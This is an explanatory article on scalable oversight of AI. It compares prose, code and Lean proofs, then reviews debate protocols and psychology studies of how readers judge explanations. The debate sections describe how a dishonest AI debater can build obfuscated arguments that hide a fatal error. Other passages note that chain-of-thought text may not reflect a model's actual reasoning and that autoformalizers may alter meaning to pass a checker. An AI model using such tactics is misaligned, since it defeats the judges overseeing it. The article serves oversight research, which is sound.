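# Formal and Informal Arguments as Material for Human Oversight of AI

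## The same argument as prose, code and machine-checked proof

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means judging what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The system can usually give an argument for its answer, which may be informal or formal. An informal argument is written in ordinary prose, including the prose of mathematics papers, and the reader fills its gaps from background knowledge. A formal argument is written in a language with exact rules, such as program code, symbolic logic or the input language of a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs), so a person or a program can check each step against the rules.

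The form of an argument matters most when the judge could not have done the work alone. Such a judge has no answer of their own to compare with and must rely on the argument, but an AI system can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems under these conditions, and asking for formal arguments is one candidate. Whether this helps people catch more errors depends a good deal on how much of the checking a machine does.

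### A false claim about a price

Take the claim that a price raised by 20% and then cut by 20% is back where it began. A fluent writer, or a fluent model, might defend it like this:

> The shop raised its price by a fifth in spring and cut it by a fifth in autumn. The changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel. A customer who stayed away all summer pays the same in autumn as she did before the increase.

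The claim is false. A 20% rise takes a price of 100 to 120, and a 20% cut then takes off 24, so the customer pays 96. The phrase "the same size" is true of the percentages but not of the amounts of money, which are 20 and 24.

Many people make this mistake without being argued into it. Chen and Rao (2007), in *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four*, studied shoppers who add successive percentage changes as if they were whole numbers. For successive changes *a* and *b*, written as fractions, the net effect is (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) − 1 = *a* + *b* + *ab*. Adding the percentages leaves out *ab*. Here *a* is 0.2 and *b* is −0.2, so the sum is zero and the missing term is −0.04, a loss of 4%. Chen and Rao open with an old newspaper report on building workers in Indianapolis who took a 20% pay cut and then got a 5% rise. The reporter wrote that the rise gave back one-fourth of the cut, but it gave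 back one-fifth, since pay of 100 fell to 80 and then rose to 84.

In *Downside financial risk is misunderstood*, Newall (2016) asked American adults nearly the same question, about a stock that gains 10% one year and loses 10% the next. Of those who saw this version first, 43.9% said the stock ended at its initial value, and only 38.8% correctly said it ended lower.

The same bad argument as a numbered derivation looks like this:

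1. Call the starting price *P*.
2. The rise adds 20%, so the price becomes *P* + 0.20*P*.
3. The cut takes off 20%, so the price becomes *P* + 0.20*P* − 0.20*P*.
4. The last two terms cancel and leave *P*.

The error can now be traced to step 3, which subtracts 20% of *P* instead of 20% of 1.20*P*. A reader who checks each line has a fair chance of noticing it, but nothing forces them to. Step 4 applies the rules of algebra correctly. The mistake was made in translating the words into symbols, which those rules don't cover.

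A few lines of code, here in the language Python, do the sum without relying on the reader's attention:

```python
price = 100
price = price * 1.20   # up by 20%
price = price * 0.80   # down by 20%
assert price == 100
```

The last line is an assertion, a condition that must hold for the program to continue. The price at that point is 96, so the program halts with an error. This check is quick and hard to dispute, but it has two weaknesses. It tests only one price, and a programmer who shared the original confusion might have written `100 + 0.20*100 - 0.20*100`, which equals 100, so the assertion would have passed.

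To cover every positive price at once, someone has to write the claim as a formal statement. In Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most, it could read:

```lean
∀ p : ℚ, p > 0 → p * (120/100) * (80/100) = p
```

The Lean statement is that for every fraction *p*, if *p* is greater than zero, then *p* times 120/100 times 80/100 equals *p*. Lean accepts this statement because it is well-formed, which doesn't require it to be true. Nobody can prove it, because the left side comes to 0.96*p*, which equals *p* only when *p* is zero, and the condition rules out zero. A user can prove in Lean that the statement is false, with 100 as the counterexample.

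Suppose, though, that the person or AI system translating the English had written this instead:

```lean
∃ p : ℚ, p * (120/100) * (80/100) = p
```

The first symbol now means "there is", so the line means only that the price returns to its start for some *p*. That is true, since zero raised by 20% and cut by 20% is still zero, and Lean accepts a one-line proof. The translator made two mistakes, changing "every" to "some" and dropping the condition that the price be positive. Either mistake alone would have left a false, unprovable statement. The first is easy to make because "a price" can mean any price or some particular price. Although Lean checked the proof correctly, a user who sees the original sentence with a note that Lean has checked it would believe something false.

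A blog post on how to read such notes, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example in which zero has the opposite effect. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so a version that omits the word "positive" is false, because setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero satisfies the equation. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will. People tend to notice this kind of mistake because somebody tries to prove the theorem and fails. In the price example, the check succeeds despite the mistake, so nobody has a reason to look again.

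### What a proof assistant does

About a century ago the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement either is an axiom, which everyone accepts at the outset, or follows from two earlier statements, some statement A and the statement that A implies the new one. Nesterov (2026), who recalls this definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has ever tried to submit an article that strictly followed it. Ordinary published proofs are informal arguments that skip what a trained reader can fill in.

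A proof assistant makes Hilbert's standard usable. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and that the checking takes so many steps that people leave it to software. A new proof can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

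Proving a statement in Lean involves finding a proof and then checking it. A user writes the statement and gives commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, which Lean expands into a full derivation. An AI system can also write the commands. The kernel, a small core program, then accepts the derivation only if every step obeys the rules. The guide *What is the kernel?* explains that a person deciding whether to believe the result can therefore ignore any bugs in the search and rely on the kernel. People still have to trust the kernel itself, so Lean now ships with four additional kernels for rechecking proofs (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

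A rejection by the kernel carries less information than an acceptance, because the statement may be false, or it may be true and the attempted proof flawed. We know the price claim is false only because its negation has been proved.

### Two different benefits

Formality might help a human judge by making the steps easier to read. The numbered derivation offers only this benefit, since no program checks it. Its layout separates the claim that the cut takes off 20% from the claim that the terms cancel, so the reader can test each one alone.

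Newall's experiments give some idea of how large such an effect might be. In one of them, some participants read a prompt to imagine $100 in the stock and think about its value after the first year and then after the second. The prompt raised the share of correct answers from 30.7% to 46.2% when the changes were 10%, and from 36.6% to 54.8% when they were 50%. Even with the prompt, more than half of the participants in the 10% case answered incorrectly. In a further experiment, Newall recorded how long people took, and the extra time accounted for the whole effect of the prompt. A stepwise layout may therefore work mainly by slowing the reader down, in which case asking people to slow down might do as well. Newall's participants were also answering a question rather than looking for faults in an argument.

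The other possible benefit is that a machine checks the steps and the person reads only the statement. This saves only a few lines of reading in the price example, but it makes it feasible to check proofs that are too long for a person to read. Hales reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read all of that for errors, and nobody needs to if the kernel works correctly.

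A person still has to check faithfulness, that is, whether the formal statement means what the informal one meant. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and says that Lean can settle only the first question. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code written to mislead, and recommends stricter checks for both.

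A successful check also doesn't show that the accompanying prose is correct. AI systems now do much of the translation from informal mathematics into Lean, which is called autoformalization. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a system whose only goal is to get Lean's acceptance may change the meaning. Even when the formal statement is faithful, the formal proof may use a different argument from the written proof, which may be wrong.

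Some mathematicians think machine checking leaves out something they care about. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman describes Lean as a mechanized version of the skeptic who refuses to believe a claim until the argument compels belief. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority and holds that he does not know such a result to be true until he has studied it and convinced himself. This objection matters less for oversight than for mathematics, since a supervisor may be content to know that a program is safe without understanding why. It still matters, though, because a person who understands an argument can notice that it proves the wrong thing.

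Evidence for one benefit is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. A 13-million-line proof that passes the kernel is not evidence that people read formal arguments well. An experiment in which people misread formulas counts against both benefits. It doesn't show that machine checking fails, but somebody still has to read the statement at the top of a checked proof, and that statement is a formula.

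### An argument is not a record of reasoning

Many AI models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text does not necessarily record how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a paper of May 2026, notes that written reasoning can look sufficient for an answer that the model actually drew directly from the question. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared two self-checking steps that looked equally important in one model's solution to a geometry problem. One left the model's chance of reaching its final answer unchanged, and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. The gap between what models write and how they reach their answers may well widen, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction in base models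 to better reasoning without written steps.

If a proof checker's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem holds, whether the proof came from insight, blind search or a model whose written thoughts played no part in producing it. But the proof is evidence only about the theorem, so someone who wants to know what an AI system was trying to do still needs other evidence.

### How to measure whether readers catch errors

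The simplest experiment gives people a mixture of right and wrong arguments and asks them to accept or reject each. The obvious score, overall accuracy (the share of verdicts that are correct), is often misleading. Here are invented results for two readers who each judge 100 arguments, 90 right and 10 wrong.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right arguments accepted, of 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Wrong arguments accepted, of 10 | 9 | 1 |
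| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| False acceptance rate | 90% | 10% |

Reader A is more accurate than Reader B but nearly useless as a check. Someone who accepted all 100 arguments without reading them would score 90%, the same as Reader B. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong items that a reader accepts as right, shows this problem. It needs to be reported with the share of right items that the reader accepts, because a reader who rejects everything is also useless but has a false acceptance rate of zero.

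Accuracy depends on both rates and on the share of wrong arguments. If *w* is that share, *R* the acceptance rate for right arguments and *F* the false acceptance rate, then accuracy is (1 − *w*)*R* + *w*(1 − *F*). If half the arguments were wrong and both readers kept the same rates, Reader A's accuracy would fall to 55% and Reader B's would stay at 90%. An accuracy figure from an experiment with few wrong arguments is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in a setting with many.

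A reader can correctly reject a claim or argument for a bad reason, so some experiments ask the reader to find the exact faulty step. In Newall's figures, for example, 14.6% of people wrongly thought the stock ended higher than it began. If asked to accept or reject the claim that the stock ends where it started, they would have correctly rejected it. They would have made up more than a quarter of those who rejected it in favour of a definite alternative (higher or lower).

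The results should also include how long readers took. If readers of a formal version catch more errors but take three times as long, they should be compared with readers of prose who had the same amount of time. When an AI system produces work continuously, errors caught per hour may matter more to its supervisor than errors caught per argument.

The last measure compares confidence with accuracy. A reader who reports being 90% sure on average but is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points. It also matters whether readers are less confident when they are wrong, because a supervisor can then send the doubtful cases to a second reader or a machine. Confidence can't help the supervisor find errors if a format makes readers equally sure of their right and wrong verdicts.

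## What theory says about arguments a limited judge can check

A supervisor who can't read a whole argument can still check parts of it, but the chance of finding an error depends on how the parts are chosen. Suppose an AI system defends an answer in 200 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and a person can judge any single step correctly. If the person checks ten steps at random, the chance of finding the wrong one is 5%. For an even chance, they would have to check 100. If a critic knows which step is wrong and points to it, the person only has to check that step. If the argument is formal, a program can check all 200 steps, and the person only has to read the formal statement being proved.

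Random checks work better when errors are common. With 20 bad steps among the 200, ten random checks find at least one about 66% of the time. Long arguments are hard to check this way when a single error can ruin them, as it can a mathematical proof or a computer program. Most of the theory concerns how to obtain a critic for such arguments and what happens when the critic can't find the error either.

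### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system as the critic. Two systems, which can be copies of one model, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in debate is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

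A debate can stay short because it follows a single line of disagreement. One debater splits a large claim into smaller ones, the opponent picks one he disputes, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to decide. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. In a smaller version of their example, the first debater, Alice, says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. Her opponent, Bob, makes her give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one must be wrong. Bob disputes a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in turn.

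| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50 to 99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75 to 99 | 5 | 4 |
| 87 to 99 | 3 | 2 |
| 93 to 99 | 2 | 1 |
| 93 to 95 | 1 | 0 |
| 93 alone | 1 | 0 |

Alice is left claiming that 93 is prime. Until now, the judge has only had to check that her counts add up. The judge divides 93 by 3 and declares Bob the winner. Doubling the range adds one round, so a range of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds. Repeatedly halving a 200-step argument reaches a single step in at most eight rounds. In every round, though, Bob has to know which half contains the error.

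### The complexity result and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues also asked how hard a question such a debate could settle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, *H* can answer the class of questions known as P. If one AI system supplies a solution for *H* to check, the class grows to NP. With two debaters taking turns, Alice can win on question *q* when

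∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening move *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further move, and so on until *H* decides for her. The theorem is that, if the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes exact prime counts over enormous ranges and perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

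The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies *H* without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI systems, however capable they become, are unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone PSPACE-hard ones. It therefore argues for building a theory of oversight around learning instead.

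Under the same generous assumptions, the judge has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) treats a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates, this takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 11 bits for 256 gates. The paper estimates that the judge would read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits.

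### Obfuscated arguments

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a group at OpenAI ran in 2019 with people as both debaters and judges. The debates were about short, tricky physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the puzzle argued, one of them for a wrong answer. The group wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Dishonest debaters had several ways to cheat, and the group changed the rules to stop them, but a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem and said they had no fix for it.

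The dishonest debater doesn't need to plan the error. In their recipe, she picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and give her answer real support. She argues for it, then repeats the process. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer, and she doesn't need to know which assumptions are false.

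Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is vastly harder. The honest debater argues from the test. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Anyone who could always tell could factor the number, because about a thousand correct answers, each halving the range, would identify the smaller factor.

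Telling the judge that something in the argument must be wrong does little to help the honest debater, because a dishonest critic can say the same of a correct argument. In both cases, the judge would see a long argument in which almost every step that anyone checks is fine. In the 200-step example, a critic who knows only that one step is bad can give each step a 0.5% chance of being the bad one. The critic can then do no better than pick steps at random, and ten tries again succeed 5% of the time.

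A judge might learn to distrust the argument about factors, since factoring is known to be much harder than testing. Barnes and Christiano found no such sign in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and also needed many steps to hold at once. In two partly written honest arguments, each already about 30 claims long, the largest disagreement over any final small claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. If errors are independent, being 90% sure of a 200-step argument requires being 99.95% sure of each step, which is possible for a proof assistant's kernel but not for a person judging a physics argument.

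Obfuscation also weakens the PSPACE result. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers in the class MA, which are roughly those with a written proof short enough for the debaters themselves to check. They add that anyone able to check that many steps could skip the debate, have both sides write out their whole proofs, and check them with a model trained to imitate a human judge.

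When the steps are formal, a proof assistant can check them, and the burden of proof moves to whoever makes the claim. A claim in a debate stands if the opponent fails to refute it, whereas Lean accepts a claim only if someone proves it. At least one of the two claims about RSA-2048 is false and so has no proof, so the dishonest argument can never be completed, even if nobody knows which claim is false. But many true claims have no proof that anyone can write down. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can give an argument whose every step a layperson could verify.

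### Prover-estimator debate

One way to deal with obfuscation is to require the whole argument in writing instead of splitting it. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras), Alice writes out every step in a form that a human could judge, Bob points to one, and the judge checks it. Bob can go through all the steps himself, so the honest side needs little more computation than the argument takes. But the written argument may be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may answer quickly using shortcuts learned from a huge amount of training data, while a version that people can judge might have to refer to much of that data.

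Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps the splitting, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The current version is in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026).

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how probable he thinks "yes" is.
2. Alice splits the question into a few subclaims and says whether Bob's last estimate was too high, too low or about right.
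3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A trusted random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule turns the marks into an answer to the question above. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.
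5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the two go through the same steps for it.
6. At the bottom, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again one level down, he is off by about one percentage point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she earns almost nothing. Bob achieves this without finding the flaw, by giving probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth when averaged over many questions. This property is called indistinguishability.

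An honest Alice also needs protection, because Bob could try to defeat a true argument by giving low probabilities. She keeps picking the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth, until he either contradicts his own earlier estimate or reaches the bottom, where a human judges the claim. The stakes rise each round so that catching him late makes up for earlier losses. Bob might still split one large error into many tiny ones, each carrying almost no penalty.

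A condition called stability rules this out. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of flipping. If a claim rests on a majority of studies and two-thirds of them support it, reversing the majority means overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. In a 200-step argument where every step must hold, if exactly one step fails and each is equally likely to be the one, each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong but the conclusion always flips, so ρ is 200.

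Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's average reward in a debate with *d* levels of splitting. An honest Alice who has a stable split and can answer every subclaim in it earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob. For every Alice, there is also a Bob who limits her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times her share of right answers, plus a small error. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per split. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so splits have to be small in practice. If training ends with Alice doing as well as she can against Bob's best response to her, she answers nearly all questions correctly.

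The result holds on average over questions, not for each one. The proof uses the true answers to construct Bob, so nobody can run that construction, and training would have to find him some other way. Without a stable split, Alice loses whether or not she is honest, which is safe but rejects true arguments. The protocol also doesn't correct systematic errors in human judgement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

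The 2025 version also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected it, and the new version appeared in July 2026. In its acknowledgements, the paper credits the proof assistant Lean with exposing gaps in one author's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor protocol that removes some of these limits. Bob can object that Alice's split is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with weights calculated from the structure of her argument. If Alice falsely reports that two-thirds of the studies support a claim, at least a quarter of the studies she lists as supporting it must not support it, so a random pick catches a lie at least a quarter of the time.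 The chance shrinks over several levels, so they have to repeat the debate. But the guarantee now covers every individual question, and each side's best strategy is to follow the protocol honestly, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. Under their bound, deciding whether all 200 steps of an argument hold, with a 90% chance of being right, takes at least 160 judgements of single steps. The human may need to make only one of them, but Bob has to work out the rest. So in this theory, most steps in a long chain of deduction still have to be checked, which a program can do with little compute if they are formal.

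### Small claims or formal language

The splitting protocols all need claims small enough for a person to judge correctly and an agreed rule for combining the answers, but none needs the claims to be in a formal language. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no, and the "program" can be instructions in English. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which involves finding the studies, dropping those with clear flaws and analysing the rest. A person still has to judge whether a flaw is clear. Only the structure has to be exact, so that everyone agrees on what follows if each step was done properly.

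Some of the most striking results need a formal language. The 11-bit check works only if both debaters and the judge know the circuit. *Probabilistic Debate Systems* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) showed that with the right debate format, a judge can tell who won, with near certainty, from a few randomly chosen bits. That is far better than the 5% from ten random checks, but the format is a mathematical encoding that ordinary written arguments lack. The classical theorem IP = PSPACE lets a judge check a single untrusted prover without an opponent. Li and colleagues think its methods are unlikely to carry over to human judgement, because someone would have to "read the code" that implements that judgement.

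In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for fuzzier ones. A single error can invalidate a proof, but a machine can check for errors. Debate suits empirical evidence, which can't be formalized but often supports its conclusion despite a few errors. This approach requires translating the mathematical subclaims into Lean faithfully, which has its own limits.

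Real arguments often mix formal and informal steps. The same paper describes a debate over software in which Bob says a function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob disputes what a library call does, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. Most of the argument is about code, but the judge decides it by looking up which version is installed.

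### Where prose breaks the guarantees

All of these protocols assume that a claim keeps one meaning from when Alice makes it until the judge rules on it. In the 2019 debates, Barnes and colleagues found that the meaning of claims written in prose often shifted. Debaters had 250 characters for an argument, too few to refer precisely to concepts that the judge didn't know. A dishonest debater could later say she had meant whatever helped her defend the part under attack.

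The price argument from the previous section is an example. Alice says that the shop raised its price by 20% and then cut it by 20%, and that equal and opposite changes cancel. If Bob disputes the cut, she says she means 20% of the higher price, which is what the shop did. If he disputes that the changes cancel, she says she means equal amounts of money, which do cancel. The judge would accept each claim when checking it alone, but the conclusion is false. In the numbered derivation, Alice has to write the cut as either 0.20*P* or 0.20 × 1.20*P*, and either choice exposes the error.

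Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination. Bob may question copies of Alice from earlier in the debate and quote their answers to the judge. The copies can't communicate with one another or see how the debate continued, so they are likely to contradict each other if Alice has no settled meaning. Like a formal definition, the procedure makes Alice fix her meaning before she knows which part Bob will attack. An AI system is easy to copy in this way, whereas human debaters could only approximate the procedure.

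Some debaters cheated without making a false claim. Some evaded questions by saying they did not understand them. Others broke the puzzle down in a misleading way and then said only true things within that framework, so Bob had no single claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano's later rules let him dispute whether the claims, taken together, support the answer. The judge must again decide this from prose, without a formal rule of inference.

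Unstated premises cause a different problem. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof of thousands of pages in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8, on page 1729, is the first mistake. Because she has called it the first, she can't retreat to an earlier step each time Bob defends this one. In a proof assistant, a step with a missing premise fails, but in prose nearly every step leaves something out, and the debaters can dispute whether an omission counts as a mistake. They may also share a premise that the judge has never heard of.

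Irving and colleagues hoped that a judge could approve a step by its logical form without knowing what the technical terms meant, but they worried that a debater might slip in a statement that only looked logical. The human debates did little to settle this, because Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and so chose puzzles that involved little of it.

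## Psychology experiments on fluent explanations and impressive notation

A judge who can't follow an argument may still react to how it looks. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater might slip in a statement that only looked logical. A 2012 experiment came close to testing this by giving readers a meaningless equation. Psychologists have done more work on prose explanations. These can leave readers thinking they understand more than they do.

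### How well people think they understand a zipper

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University described it in a 2002 paper. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
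2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which a causal chain connected the steps.
4. They tried a question that they could answer correctly only if they understood the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of the items again.

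The second ratings were lower. Later researchers calculated a moderate effect size of 0.49 from two of the 2002 studies, which means that the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average final rating would be lower than about 69% of the initial ratings.

Rozenblit and Keil warned some participants that a test was coming, to check whether people just rate themselves carelessly when nothing depends on it. The warning made the fall in ratings smaller but did not remove it, according to Skeptophilia's *the illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post that quotes the paper. Writing any explanation may also make people more modest about everything. A doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, examines in six preregistered experiments whether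 explaining a zipper changes how well people think they understand unrelated things, such as how snow forms. To the extent that it does, the fall reflects general caution as well as the discovery of particular gaps.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people's ratings of their own knowledge fell more for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the illusion as absent for procedures and greatly diminished for facts and narratives. One plausible reason is that people can quickly check whether they know a capital by trying to name it. A mechanism has layers, so someone who knows that the slider of a zipper pushes the teeth together can easily mistake this for knowing why the teeth then hold.

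The traditional explanation is roughly that people confuse understanding a general causal pattern with being able to spell out the steps. They may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

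People also judge their own knowledge by fluency, which is how easy or hard a mental task feels. Fluency is a somewhat useful guide, since people tend to recall less of what they found hard to process. But a text can be easy to read only because its writer was skilled, and AI systems write smoothly whether or not they are right.

The basic result has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Other researchers have found it in children and experts, and for government policies.

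Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who had to explain how a policy worked became more moderate about it. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat this, in 2021 and 2023. Those attempts tested political views, so they don't count against the fall in people's ratings of how well they understand zippers.

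Gaviria and Corredor tested 255 college students on events from their country's history. Some gave their first ratings under time pressure while holding patterns and syllables in memory. These conditions had no direct effect on the size of the students' illusion of understanding, but students who reasoned more analytically showed a smaller illusion. In Newall's experiments on stock prices, extra time accounted for the whole benefit of a stepwise prompt, but Gaviria and Corredor's results suggest that time alone may not correct people's view of their own understanding.

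All of these studies measure how well people feel they understand something. Participants worked from their own knowledge rather than checking an argument with a mistake in it, so the studies don't measure how many errors a reader catches. A person may overrate her understanding of zippers and still notice a false statement about them. The link to oversight is indirect, in that people who think they understand something have less reason to keep checking it.

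In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) studied students who watched a short explanatory video about physics. In their first experiment, with 244 students, some also did a demanding task afterward that required them to apply the explanation to a new situation. These students had less of an illusion of understanding than those who only watched the video (effect size 0.69). Mathematics teachers use a similar idea in self-explanation training, where students explain each line of a proof to themselves. In the physics study, students who knew less beforehand were more prone to the illusion. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also cite earlier work in which videos presented common misconceptions as correct science, and learners felt they had understood. Those learners missed an error, but nobody had asked them to look for one.

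### Explanations from AI systems

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, gave AI systems a defect and tested whether explanations helped people find it. The systems answered questions about pictures. The researchers chose cases that a system got right when it received the picture in colour and wrong when it received it in grey. Participants always saw the colour version and didn't know about the change. Eighty of them saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the systems' explanations.

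One question was whether a picture contained more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. A system that was given a grey version of the picture answered yes, and its stated reason was that there was a large yellow shiny cylinder, two metal spheres and a metal cube. The system had no colour information, and the objects it listed imply that the answer is no.

Participants who read explanations rated the systems higher on everything, including the ability to recognise colours, although the researchers had expected the explanations to expose the defect. For the wrong answers, average ratings of overall competence on a five-point scale ran from 1.60 to 1.91 without explanations and from 1.88 to 2.21 with them, depending on the system and the set of pictures. Ratings stayed low in both groups, presumably because people could see from the picture that the answer was wrong, a check that isn't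 available to someone judging a hard argument.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, put people nearer to that position. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. Each question came with a response from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time, though participants didn't know this. The response could include an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

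| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Wrong answers did well even without an explanation because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. On such questions, the wrong answer tends to sound more plausible than the right one.

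Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy rose slightly because the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones. On these figures, explanations would lower accuracy only if more than about 70% of the answers were wrong. But a supervisor trying to catch errors would care more about the false acceptance rate, which rose from 78.2% to 82.8%.

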